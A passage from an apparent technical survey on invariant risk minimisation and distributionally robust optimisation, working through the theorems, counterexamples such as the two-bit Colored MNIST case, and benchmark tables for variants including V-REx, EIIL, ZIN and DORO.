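ERM relied mainly on colour and did much worse than chance in the test environment. Its training accuracy was a little above the 85 per cent that colour alone would give, presumably because the network memorised some of the noisy labels. IRMv1's accuracy was almost 17 points lower than ERM's in the training environments and almost 50 points higher in the test environment. IRMv1 was not told that colour was the problem, and had only the information about which environment each image came from and a 10-point difference between the training environments in how often colour predicted the label correctly.

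Colour still influenced the IRMv1 model. Its test accuracy was 6 points below the greyscale model's and varied more from run to run. Arjovsky and colleagues also plotted how often the label was 1 at each value of the network's output. For an invariant model, the curves for the three environments would coincide. The IRMv1 model's curves were much closer together than the ERM model's, but they diverged at extreme outputs. Arjovsky and colleagues suspect that there were too few images in that range to estimate the small differences between the training environments.

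Colored MNIST is a favourable case for the method because the two training environments differ only in how reliably colour predicts the label, and the digits look the same in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues write on their web page for the paper, last changed in April 2022, that making the idea work at scale "remains a thorny problem", though they think it is too early to give up.

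## The premises of invariant learning and where they fail

IRM protects a model in new environments only if five things are true:

1. The training environments differ enough to expose every unstable feature.
2. The IRMv1 penalty is zero only for invariant predictors.
3. The penalty still has an effect when the model is a large neural network.
4. Somebody has recorded which environment each training example came from.
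5. Features with a stable relation to the label give the best predictions in new environments.

All five fail in at least some cases, though a few of the counterexamples are narrower than they first appear.

### Enough different environments

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, work out how many environments IRM needs in a simple model of classification. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. It comes with $d_c$ invariant features $z_c$ and $d_e$ environmental features $z_e$:

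$$z_c \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I).$$

Only $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ differ between environments. The model is trained on unlimited data from each of $E$ environments. Its input is $x = f(z_c, z_e)$, where $f$ mixes the features without losing information.

If $f$ is linear and $E > d_e$, every linear representation that satisfies the IRM constraint ignores the environmental features, apart from degenerate cases. If instead $E \le d_e$ and the means $\mu_e$ are linearly independent, some representation that uses environmental features also satisfies the constraint and has a lower training risk than the best invariant predictor, so IRM selects it over that predictor.

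For example, suppose two environmental features have variance 1 and means equal to the label $y$ times $(2, 1)$ in one training environment and $(1, 2)$ in the other. Neither feature is stable by itself, but their sum has mean $3y$ and variance 2 in both environments. The optimal classifier therefore gives the sum a weight of 3 in both, and the sum appears invariant. In a new environment where the multipliers are $(-2, -1)$, the sum points to the wrong label. A third training environment with multipliers $(1, 1)$ would rule out the sum, because the optimal weight there is 2, and would rule out every other combination of the two features as well.

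This threshold is lower than the one Arjovsky and colleagues proved. With ten inputs, five of them unstable, it requires six environments instead of eight. But Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complex data such as images to have far more environmental features than there are environments to train on. They also show that when there are too few environments, a predictor that uses only environmental features can satisfy the constraint and make fewer training errors than the invariant one.

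If $f$ is non-linear, even a large number of environments may not be enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that draws a ball around the typical environmental features of each training environment. Inside the balls it uses only the invariant features, and everywhere else it uses all the features, as ERM would. When $\sigma_e = 1$, the share of training data outside the balls is at most

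$$\exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{8}\, d_e \min\{\epsilon - 1, (\epsilon-1)^2\}\right),$$

where $\epsilon > 1$ sets the size of the balls. For $d_e = 100$ and $\epsilon = 2$, this is about 4 in a million. The penalty shrinks with the square of this share, so the predictor looks almost perfectly invariant. But if the mean of a new environment is far enough from all the training means, nearly all its data fall outside the balls and the predictor behaves like ERM. If the correlations also reverse strongly enough, it gets about 97 per cent of the inputs wrong.

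The theorem proves that such a predictor exists and scores well on the penalised objective, but not that training would find it. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) add in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorise them.

They also have a more encouraging result for inputs and labels with finitely many possible values. Suppose the environments form a family indexed by some parameters, and every probability is an analytic function of those parameters, which roughly means that its values in one small region determine it everywhere. Then, for almost any two environments, whatever is invariant across both is invariant across the whole family. If the probabilities are only continuous, something can be invariant across infinitely many training environments but not across the whole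 family.

Toyota and Fukumizu (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, offer the most general defence of the method. They split the input into two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and allow every environment in which $Y$ has one fixed distribution given $X_1$, whatever happens to $X_2$. They prove that any exact solution to the IRM problem minimises the worst-case risk over all these environments, under four conditions:

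- Every continuous representation that is invariant across the training environments is invariant across all environments.
- The training environments together cover all values of $X_1$.
- The representation has more dimensions than $X_1$.
- In regression, the density of $Y$ given $X_1$ is continuous. In classification, every value of $X_1$ leaves at least two labels possible.

Developers can satisfy the condition on dimensions by choosing a large representation. The condition on labels is odder, since it excludes tasks like telling cows from camels if the animal's shape determines the label. The condition on representations is the demanding one, and it roughly restates the premise that the environments are diverse enough. Toyota and Fukumizu say that nobody has yet worked out which training environments satisfy it in their setting. Their theorem also covers only the exact IRM problem, not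 IRMv1.

Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, argue that developers with only a few training domains cannot verify sufficient conditions of this kind. They also identify a necessary condition, that the representation must keep all the information in the input about the stable features. They argue that methods that push hard for invariance can discard some of this information, and that this is one reason such methods often fail to beat ERM.

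### What the IRMv1 penalty measures

Kamath and colleagues reduce each Colored MNIST image to two bits. The label $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The first bit, $X_1$, represents the digit and equals $Y$ flipped with probability $\alpha$, which is the same in every environment. The second bit, $X_2$, represents the colour and equals $Y$ flipped with probability $\beta$, which depends on the environment. In the original experiment, $\alpha$ was 0.25, and $\beta$ was 0.1 and 0.2 in the two training environments and 0.9 in the test environment.

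Now let $\alpha = 0.1$ and let the training environments have $\beta = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.25$. Consider predictors that output $a$ when both bits are $+1$ and $b$ when $X_1 = +1$ and $X_2 = -1$, with the signs reversed for the opposite inputs. With squared error, the IRMv1 penalty is zero in an environment when

$$(0.9 - 0.8\beta)\,a^2 + (0.1 + 0.8\beta)\,b^2 = (0.9 - \beta)\,a + (\beta - 0.1)\,b.$$

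Both sides are linear in $\beta$, so a pair $(a, b)$ that satisfies the equation in two environments satisfies it in all of them. Four pairs do so, and adding environments cannot rule out any of them. Two of these solutions, $(0, 0)$ and $(0.8, 0.8)$, ignore the colour, as we would want. The other two, $(0.956, 0.294)$ and $(0.294, 0.956)$, depend on it. IRMv1 with a very large $\lambda$ selects the solution with the lowest training loss, which is $(0.956, 0.294)$.

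| Predictor | $a$ | $b$ | Loss at $\beta=0.2$ | Loss at $\beta=0.25$ | Loss at $\beta=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.938 | 0.446 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Invariant predictor | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, very large $\lambda$ | 0.956 | 0.294 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The loss is half the squared error. Kamath and colleagues report 0.28 for ERM at $\beta = 0.9$, but the values of $a$ and $b$ give 0.30. IRMv1 relies on the colour more than ERM does and has a higher loss when the colour reverses. Adding more environments would not change which predictor IRMv1 selects as long as the average $\beta$ stayed below about 0.29.

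The chosen predictor is not invariant. When both bits are $+1$, the average label is 0.946 in the first training environment, 0.929 in the second and 0 in the test environment. The penalty does not detect this because it measures only whether rescaling all the outputs together would reduce the loss. In both training environments, the outputs are too large when the bits agree and too small when they disagree, and these errors cancel in the slope. Replacing the single number $w$ with a linear classifier on many features would not help, since Kamath and colleagues show that this allows exactly the same predictors.

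The damage in this example is limited because all three predictors have the same sign as $X_1$, so they all classify 90 per cent of cases correctly in every environment and differ only in their confidence. Repeating the algebra for other values of $\alpha$ shows that the two unwanted solutions exist only when $\alpha$ is below about 0.146. Colored MNIST has 25 per cent label noise, which rules them out, but they might exist in a cleaner dataset.

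The failure was milder in real networks. When Kamath and colleagues trained the original architecture 100 times with random settings, IRMv1 easily beat ERM on the original problem and had about the same test loss on the new one. ERM's advantage on the new problem became clearer when the network processed digit and colour separately.

These runs also revealed a weakness in the original experiment, in which Arjovsky and colleagues chose the settings for IRMv1 partly by its accuracy in the test environment. Choosing by the training objective alone would have selected a model with a notably higher test loss than a predictor that always outputs zero.

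Even the exact IRM problem can favour the wrong predictor. In another example by Kamath and colleagues, $0.3X_1$ and $0.3X_2$ are both invariant. The loss of the first is always 0.47, and the loss of the second is $0.47 + 0.09\theta$, where $\theta$ varies between environments. If $\theta$ is negative in every training environment, IRM selects $0.3X_2$, which has the higher loss wherever $\theta$ is positive.

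An alternative is to compare the risks themselves. Krueger and colleagues proposed this in 2020 under the name risk extrapolation. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, explain the idea as follows. The risk on a mixture of environments is the same mixture of their risks. Risk extrapolation also allows negative weights. If the risks in two environments are 0.1 and 0.2, weights of $-1$ and 2 give 0.3, which stands for an imaginary environment where the difference between the two is exaggerated. Training against the worst such combination punishes any difference between the risks. A simpler and more stable version, V-REx, penalises their variance:

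$$\min_f \ \sum_{e} R^e(f) + \gamma \operatorname{Var}\{R^1(f), \dots, R^E(f)\}.$$

In the two-bit example, V-REx with a large $\gamma$ finds the right answer. The risk is equal across environments only if $a = b$ or $a + b = 2.5$, and among these pairs the lowest risk is at $a = b = 0.8$.

But V-REx fails on the worked example with the cause $X_1$ and the effect $X_2$, where IRMv1 succeeded. The correct predictor, $\hat{Y} = X_1$, has risks of 10 and 20 in the two environments, so it incurs a variance penalty. The only linear predictor with equal risks is $\hat{Y} = X_2$, whose risk is 1 in both environments. V-REx would therefore select the effect over the cause. V-REx is sensible only if the label is about equally noisy in every environment, which IRM does not require. Rosenfeld and colleagues also extend their theorems to penalties on the variance of risks, so having too few environments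 is a problem for V-REx as well.

### The penalty in a large network

A network with enough parameters can fit its training data almost perfectly, and the IRMv1 penalty then all but disappears. Let $R(w)$ be the risk in one environment when we multiply all the outputs by $w$, and let $g$ be its slope at $w = 1$. Suppose this slope changes at a rate of at most $L$. Moving $w$ by $g/L$ in the downhill direction then reduces the risk by at least $g^2/2L$. Since the risk cannot fall below zero,

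$$g^2 \le 2L\,R(1).$$

Yoshida and Slavakis prove this bound for the training environments. With squared error and outputs close to $\pm 1$, $L$ is about 2, so a training risk of 0.001 limits the penalty to 0.004. The bound holds whichever features the network uses, so a network that recognises cows by the grass around them and memorises the few cows on sand has a penalty near zero, as does one that recognises the animal itself.

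Increasing $\lambda$ isn't a good remedy, because with finite data no useful predictor is exactly invariant. Kamath and colleagues give an example with three environments in which $\alpha$ is 0.25 and $\beta$ is 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. When they shifted these probabilities by at most half a percentage point, as sampling noise might, the only predictor that satisfied the constraint exactly was the one that always outputs zero.

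Yoshida and Slavakis try to strengthen the penalty by extrapolating it. They replace the squared average slope with the average of the squared slopes of individual examples, because only the second combines linearly across environments. One variant, mm-IRMv1, uses the largest weighted combination of the environments' penalties, allowing negative weights. With two environments and a minimum weight of $-1$, this is twice the larger penalty minus the smaller one. The other, v-IRMv1, adds the variance of the penalties.

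They tested these on a regression problem with two training environments that were made increasingly similar. IRMv1's error on the causal weights rose from 0.49 to 0.80 and then 1.42, while mm-IRMv1's was 0.22, 0.22 and 1.01. The results for the most different pair vary too widely between runs to mean much, but mm-IRMv1's improvement over IRMv1 for the middle pair is large. No variant did well when the environments were nearly identical.

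They also trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on four datasets. Two have artificial colours that correlate with the label, and the other two, PACS and VLCS, contain ordinary images in different styles or from different sources.

| Test accuracy (%) | Colored MNIST | Colored FashionMNIST | PACS | VLCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.9 ± 0.6 | 28.4 ± 0.1 | 76.7 ± 0.6 | 57.7 ± 0.3 |
| IRMv1 | 64.7 ± 0.5 | 74.3 ± 1.1 | 75.5 ± 1.4 | 58.4 ± 0.5 |
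| v-IRMv1 | 68.1 ± 0.4 | 74.8 ± 0.5 | 75.9 ± 3.8 | 58.4 ± 2.1 |
| mm-IRMv1 | 66.8 ± 0.6 | 73.5 ± 0.4 | 72.7 ± 3.9 | 59.0 ± 1.1 |

The variants gain 2 to 3 points on Colored MNIST but show no clear gain on other datasets. On PACS and VLCS, no method is reliably better than ERM. During the last 50 passes through the Colored MNIST data, the penalty of plain IRMv1 was close to zero although its test accuracy was lower than that of the variants, which fits the theory. But the new penalties also vanish once the network fits every example, because the argument that bounds the slope of a risk also bounds the slope for each example by its own loss.

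*Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization* (Wang, Lai and Zhong, 2025) builds on the interpretation of the IRMv1 penalty as a form of total variation, a measure of how much a function changes that engineers use to remove noise from images. Its main variant penalises the absolute slope instead of its square, and a second network adjusts $\lambda$ during training to make the penalty as large as possible. Compared with IRM, this variant raised accuracy in the worst test environment by about 1.5 to 3 points on four classification tasks and reduced the worst-case squared error in predicting house prices from 0.64 to 0.48.

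The gains are fairly consistent, but the comparisons do not include ERM. They also provide little evidence about large networks, because most of the models were small. The census income model, for example, had 16 hidden units.

Tail reweighting, a 2026 successor by Wang and colleagues, addresses the cancellation of slopes within an environment. It gives difficult examples more weight and computes the penalty on the reweighted data. In the hardest of three synthetic tests, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 68.4 per cent, compared with 60.5 per cent for reweighting the prediction loss alone.

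### Environments that nobody recorded

Many datasets come without environment labels. In 2021, Creager and colleagues proposed environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL) to infer them. EIIL trains an ordinary reference model, divides the examples into groups that maximise that model's invariance penalty, and then runs an invariant learning method on these groups.

If the reference model for Colored MNIST relies on colour, the division tends to separate the images whose colour matches the label from those whose colour does not. Colour then looks extremely unstable, so the invariant method drops it. The procedure works only if the reference model relies on the wrong feature, because if it relies on the digit, the division makes the digit look unstable instead.

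Lin and colleagues proved in 2022 that no method can learn the invariant features from pooled data alone, without further assumptions or information. The two-bit problem shows why. Suppose $X_1$ flips with probability 0.15 everywhere, and $X_2$ flips with probability 0.1 in one environment and 0.2 in another of equal size. In the pooled data, both bits flip independently with probability 0.15. If the roles are swapped, so that $X_2$ is stable and $X_1$ varies, the pooled data have the same distribution but the correct predictor is different. No algorithm can tell the two cases apart without more information about the examples.

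Lin and colleagues therefore use auxiliary information, such as where or when an example was recorded. In their method, ZIN, one network uses this information to assign examples to environments and is trained to maximise the penalty, while the main model is trained to minimise it. The assumption now concerns the choice of auxiliary variables, which the label must not influence.

Wang and colleagues compared these two methods with IRM in their total-variation experiments. They gave IRM the recorded environments, but the other two methods had to infer them.

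| Accuracy in the worst test environment (%) | IRM | EIIL | ZIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | 85.6 | 71.6 | 73.4 |
| Smiling faces (CelebA) | 74.1 | 72.4 | 60.3 |
| Land cover from satellite data | 64.3 | 66.1 | 64.7 |
| Census income | 80.5 | 74.0 | 80.6 |

Recorded environments helped most on the synthetic data. In the face data, the experimenters had made smiling correlate with gender, and IRM had gender as its environment label. ZIN had only seven other attributes, such as eyeglasses and blond hair, and did much worse. The recorded environments didn't help on the satellite data, and they made results worse on house prices. There, IRM treated each decade of construction as an environment and had a worst-case error of 0.64, while ZIN inferred its own environments from the year of construction and had an error of 0.45. A recorded label therefore helps only if it divides the data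 where the unstable relation changes.

### Whether stable features predict best

A developer who knows which features cause the outcome may still be wrong to use only those. Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this on 16 tabular datasets, each split between familiar and new domains. They sorted the features in each dataset into causes, arguable causes, effects of the outcome and other correlated variables. According to the summary by Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) in *When Shift Happens*, models that used all the features did better than models restricted to causes or arguable causes, in both the familiar and the new domains.

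This tests the premise, not IRM, because people drew up the lists of causes by judgement. *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (2023) reuses the lists to test a method that searches for invariant rules. As its models grew, the method generally kept selecting more of the listed causes, while the ordinary algorithm could stall. The paper relates its results to an earlier finding that using only causal variables lowers accuracy, and describes this as a trade-off between understanding and predicting.

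Reddy and colleagues attribute the advantage of using all the columns to hidden confounding, in which an unrecorded variable $U$ influences both the inputs and the outcome. One of their example tasks is predicting who receives food stamps, where each state has its own eligibility rules. If the distribution of $U$ changes, the inputs, the outcome and the relation between them can all change. The relation between inputs and outcome given $U$ stays the same, but a model cannot condition on $U$ because it is not in the data.

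A small example shows what this does to a predictor. Let $U$ have a constant value $\mu$ in each environment, and let

$$X = \mu + N_1, \qquad Y = X - 2\mu + N_2,$$

where both noise terms have variance 1. Within every environment, $Y$ rises by 1 when $X$ rises by 1. But if we pool equal amounts of data from environments with $\mu = -3$, 0 and 3, the fitted slope is about $-0.7$. The trend has reversed, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox. The variable $X$ is a genuine cause of $Y$, yet a given value of $X$ implies a different average $Y$ in each environment. In a similar simulation by Reddy and colleagues, IRM, V-REx and group DRO all learned the wrong trend, as ordinary regression did.

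The remedy is to learn how the relation depends on the environment. Here the average of $X$ in an environment is $\mu$, so a model that receives this average as an extra input can learn $Y = X - 2\bar{X}$, which is correct in every environment. Reddy and colleagues do much the same with the mean, spread and quantiles of the inputs. But computing the average in a new environment requires a batch of unlabelled inputs, so this method is closer to domain adaptation than to a defence prepared in advance.

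Additional columns can serve the same purpose without such a batch. A column that causes nothing may still carry information about $U$, which would explain why models with all the columns did better in Nastl and Hardt's tests. The later conference version, *When Shift Happens* (2026), includes this in its practical advice on choosing inputs. The idea also fits Liu and colleagues' suspicion that missing columns cause most of the changed relations in tabular data.

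Hidden confounding should matter less in images, but stable features can still be insufficient for good predictions. Diaz, Golland and colleagues (2026), in *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization*, study how to outline organs and lesions in 3D medical scans. They used a pretrained network whose features barely change between scanner types. Training on these features alone did no better in new domains than training on the raw images with heavy augmentation (random alterations of the training images).

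They also prove that if the unstable features add any information about the label, then in every environment the best predictor that uses both kinds of feature beats the best one that uses only stable features. This result is of limited use because the best predictor that uses both differs from one environment to the next, and there is no way to tell from training which one a new hospital needs. Their method gives the network both kinds of feature and hides some at random during training, so that it cannot depend on the unstable ones alone.

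Invariance does help when the unstable features become misleading. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) shows theoretically that if the inputs include effects of the label, or if there are confounders, ERM remains biased however much data it has, while IRM approaches the ideal predictor.

In the two-bit version of the original Colored MNIST problem, the invariant predictor beats ERM, which follows the colour, only when the colour is wrong more than 25 per cent of the time. That error rate is higher than in either training environment. At $\beta = 0.9$, ERM's loss is 0.985, compared with 0.375 for the invariant predictor and 0.5 for always predicting zero.

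*Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (2015) reports something similar in real gene data. The task was to predict one gene's activity from that of other genes after an experiment had disturbed one of the predictors. When the disturbed gene was correlated with the target but did not cause it, models restricted to an invariant subset of genes made less severe mistakes than models fitted to the pooled data. However, a baseline that always predicted the mean also did comparatively well in those cases.

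## Distributionally robust optimisation and its uncertainty sets

The guarantee of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) covers only the distributions in the uncertainty set, so its value depends on how the developer chooses that set. DRO does not try to identify which relations are stable.

### A game against an adversary

Let $P$ be the training distribution, $Z$ an example with its label, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $\mathcal{U}$ the uncertainty set. The objective is

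$$\min_\theta\ \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{U}}\ \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell(\theta; Z)].$$

This is a game between a learner, who chooses $\theta$, and an imaginary adversary, who then picks the distribution in $\mathcal{U}$ on which that $\theta$ has the highest expected loss. If the deployment distribution lies in $\mathcal{U}$, the expected loss there cannot exceed the value of the game.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces DRO to a 1958 paper by Herbert Scarf on how much stock to order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Very different distributions can share a mean and variance, so an uncertainty set defined by these two values always includes some implausible distributions. Later work therefore often uses a ball, which contains every distribution within some distance $\rho$ of the training data. When $\rho = 0$, the ball contains only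 the empirical distribution of the training data, so DRO is the same as ERM.

The radius $\rho$ can be chosen to protect against sampling error or distribution shift. Some researchers only want to guard against the error of estimating one fixed distribution from a finite sample, so they shrink $\rho$ as the sample grows. Duchi and Namkoong (2018) point out in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* that protection against shift needs a radius that stays fixed regardless of sample size. A proof that covers sampling error therefore may not cover shift.

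### Divergence balls

An $f$-divergence compares $Q$ with $P$ through the ratio of their densities, $r(z) = q(z)/p(z)$:

$$D_f(Q \,\|\, P) = \mathbb{E}_P[f(r(Z))],$$

where $f$ is convex and $f(1) = 0$. Choosing $f(t) = t \log t$ gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and $f(t) = \frac{1}{2}(t-1)^2$ gives the chi-square divergence. Since $\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] = \mathbb{E}_P[r\,\ell]$, the adversary in effect multiplies the loss of each training example by a weight. The weights cannot be negative, they must average 1, and $\mathbb{E}_P[f(r)]$ must not exceed $\rho$.

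For example, suppose there are ten training examples. The model's loss is 0.1 on two of them, 0.2 on another two, 0.3 on two more and 0.4 on a further two. On the last two examples, the losses are 1.0 and 3.0. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.84. For a chi-square ball that is not too large, the worst-case loss is the mean plus $\sqrt{2\rho}$ standard deviations, which is 1.44 at $\rho = 0.5$. The adversary gives the example with loss 3.0 a weight of 3.9 and the two easiest examples a weight of 0.4 each.

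Duchi and Namkoong tested such balls on simulated data, which they labelled with a linear rule before flipping 10 per cent of the labels. They trained linear classifiers on 100 points and then rotated the rule. ERM had the lowest average hinge loss without rotation, and the most robust model had the lowest after a large rotation. Hinge loss grows with the confidence of a mistake, so the robust models may have had lower loss because they were less confident rather than because they were right more often.

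Larger sets also need more data. Duchi and Namkoong prove that the excess worst-case loss from having only $n$ examples shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/2}$ for a chi-square ball. If $f(t)$ grows only as $t^{1.5}$, the ball is larger and the rate can be as slow as $n^{-1/3}$, so halving this excess can take eight times as much data instead of four.

*Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) notes that KL and chi-square balls contain no distribution that puts probability where the reference distribution has none. With these sets, the adversary can only reweight the support of the reference distribution.

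### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level $\alpha$ is the mean of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the losses. For the ten losses above, it is 0.6 at $\alpha = 1$, 1.02 at $\alpha = 0.5$, 2.0 at $\alpha = 0.2$ and 3.0 at $\alpha = 0.1$. An equivalent formula avoids sorting the losses:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta) = \inf_{\eta}\left\{ \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_P[(\ell(\theta; Z) - \eta)_+] + \eta \right\},$$

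where $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative values with zero. At $\alpha = 0.2$, any threshold $\eta$ between 0.4 and 1.0 gives the minimum of 2.0.

The uncertainty set for CVaR consists of every subpopulation that makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the training distribution, so CVaR is attractive when nobody has recorded the groups. If half the animals are cows and 10 per cent of the cows stand on sand, cows on sand are 5 per cent of the data. Their average loss cannot exceed CVaR at $\alpha = 0.05$, even if nobody knows that the background matters.

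A chi-square ball can provide the same protection, but its bound may be much looser. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) prove in *DORO* that a radius of $\frac{1}{2}(1/\alpha - 1)^2$ is enough to cover every group of size $\alpha$ or more. For $\alpha = 0.2$ the radius is 8, which lets the adversary put all the weight on the worst of the ten examples. The bound is then 3.0, compared with 2.0 for CVaR.

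Duchi and Namkoong show the effect of a very small $\alpha$ when estimating a mean with squared error. Suppose 90 per cent of the data cluster around 0 and the rest around 10, with the same Gaussian noise in both clusters. ERM estimates the overall average, 1. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the CVaR estimate approaches 5, the value that minimises the larger of the two clusters' errors, although the method uses no cluster labels.

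### Wasserstein balls

The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into another:

$$W_1(P, Q) = \inf_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(Z, Z') \sim \pi}[d(Z, Z')],$$

where $\pi$ ranges over the ways of pairing examples from $P$ with examples from $Q$, and $d$ is a distance that the developer chooses. With a budget of $\rho$, the adversary can move every example a distance $\rho$, or move a tenth of them $10\rho$. It can therefore create inputs that do not occur in training. Once $\rho$ reaches the largest distance between any two possible inputs, the ball includes the distributions that put all their probability on one scenario, as *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) explains.

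Searching over all these distributions sounds hopeless, but Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, show that under mild assumptions the problem reduces to a finite convex one. For some linear models, the answer is very simple. Suppose the model's score is $w \cdot x$, the loss is the hinge or logistic loss, and the adversary can move inputs but not change labels. Moving an input by a distance $d$ changes the score, and hence the loss, by at most $d\,\|w\|$. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, use an earlier result that the worst case attains this limit:

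$$\sup_{W_1(P, Q) \le \rho} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(w; Z)] = \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(w; Z)] + \rho\,\|w\|.$$

(In general the norm is the dual of the one that measures distance.) DRO is then ERM with a penalty on large weights, a standard remedy for overfitting. With Euclidean distance, equal weights on green pixels and on an animal's shape receive the same penalty, so it offers no particular protection against a spurious background.

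With squared error, the worst-case expected loss over this ball is infinite for any non-zero $w$. The adversary can use its whole budget to move a share $\rho/R$ of the data by a distance $R$. The loss on that share grows as $R^2$, so the expected loss grows in proportion to $R$, without limit.

The distance $d$ also has to reflect the shifts that might happen. Measured in pixels, a photograph of a cow in a pasture may be much closer to a slightly blurred copy of itself than to a photograph of the same cow on a beach. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces*, Chen, Shi and Soh (2026) construct a case where any ball around the estimate that contains the true distribution also contains a misleading one, which omits nearly a third of the curve where the outcomes lie. The squared distance from the estimate is 0.0340 for the true distribution and 0.0333 for the misleading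 one.

### Contrived worst cases

The radius of a divergence ball limits how much weight the adversary can move, but not which examples receive it. The worst 5 per cent of losses might come from a mix of cows on sand, blurred pictures and mislabelled camels. DRO then trains the model to do well on just those images, even though no real deployment would consist of them alone.

*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) addresses this by restricting the adversary to weights that a simple function can compute, for instance from background colour or brightness. A simple function can pick out cows on sand but not a random scatter of mislabelled images. The method matched the performance of DRO with known groups without needing group labels for the training examples. It depends on the assumption that real shifts follow simple features.

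Experiments also suggest that an uncertainty set large enough to cover the smallest group can be too pessimistic to train on. Zhai and colleagues trained a classifier for blond hair on the CelebA face photographs. The smallest group made up about 0.8 per cent of the data, but worst-group accuracy was highest at $\alpha = 0.1$ for CVaR and 0.3 for chi-square DRO. At those settings, the theorem gives no guarantee for the smallest group.

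### Outliers and wrong labels

Mislabelled examples tend to have high losses, so DRO gives them extra weight. Zhai and colleagues demonstrated the problem on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether criminal defendants will reoffend, where both CVaR and chi-square DRO did worse than ERM and their accuracy fluctuated during training. The researchers then trained an ERM model, deleted the 200 training examples with the highest loss, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000 of the 5,049 examples. On the remaining data, DRO was accurate and stable. When they flipped 20 per cent of the remaining labels, ERM did only slightly worse, but DRO did much worse.

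The deletion step removes hard examples, which aren't necessarily errors, so it doesn't show how many outliers the original data contained. The flipped labels are better evidence because the researchers knew those labels were wrong.

Their remedy, DORO, assumes that a fraction $\epsilon$ of the training data are outliers. It discards the highest-loss fraction $\epsilon$ of each batch and computes the DRO loss on the rest. Formally, it minimises

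$$\inf_{P'}\left\{ \mathcal{R}_{\text{DRO}}(\theta; P') : P_{\text{train}} = (1-\epsilon)P' + \epsilon \tilde{P} \text{ for some } \tilde{P} \right\},$$

where $\mathcal{R}_{\text{DRO}}$ is the worst-case loss around $P'$. In the example with ten losses, $\epsilon = 0.1$ removes the loss of 3.0, and CVaR at $\alpha = 0.2$ falls from 2.0 to 0.73. That is an improvement if the example had the wrong label. If it was the only cow on sand, DORO has thrown away the very example that DRO was supposed to protect.

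Zhai and colleagues tested the method on COMPAS, CelebA and the toxic-comment task from WILDS. The table gives worst-group accuracy with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | COMPAS | CelebA | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.8 ± 0.2 | 53.9 ± 2.0 | 64.6 ± 2.5 |
| CVaR | 68.2 ± 0.3 | 66.4 ± 2.3 | 63.9 ± 4.4 |
| CVaR with DORO | 69.1 ± 0.1 | 72.2 ± 3.1 | 68.0 ± 2.1 |
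| Chi-square DRO | 67.3 ± 0.6 | 67.8 ± 3.2 | 65.6 ± 1.5 |
| Chi-square with DORO | 69.2 ± 0.1 | 68.3 ± 1.8 | 67.2 ± 2.5 |

DORO scores higher than the corresponding DRO method in every case, though several intervals overlap and the gain over ERM on COMPAS is tiny. On CelebA, most of the improvement over ERM came from DRO itself, but average accuracy fell from 95.0 per cent with ERM to 82.8 per cent with CVaR. DORO also made training steadier, reducing the standard deviation of CVaR's average accuracy across passes through the data from 11.5 points to 4.0.

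The comparison still used group labels, because Zhai and colleagues chose the settings and the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on validation data. They also tried choosing them without group labels, but none of the methods they tried was satisfactory.

The theoretical guarantee is loose too. If the loss has a root mean square of at most $\sigma$ on clean data, the worst group's risk is at most the larger of three times the DORO loss and $3\alpha^{-1}\sigma\sqrt{\epsilon/(1-\epsilon)}$. With a smallest group of 10 per cent and 1 per cent outliers, the second quantity is already about $3\sigma$. Li and colleagues object that nobody has proved that the DORO algorithm finds even an approximation of the minimum to which the guarantee applies. They offer an algorithm that provably does so, with an error at most proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, but only for Wasserstein balls and linear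 predictors.

### When DRO returns the ERM classifier

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, prove that a divergence ball can be useless for classification even without outliers. What usually matters in use is the error rate, which counts each mistake as 1 and each correct answer as 0. The adversary then gives every mistake the same extra weight, so the worst case depends only on how many mistakes there are. For a chi-square ball with $\rho = 0.5$, an error rate $e$ of up to one half becomes

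$$e + \sqrt{e(1-e)}.$$

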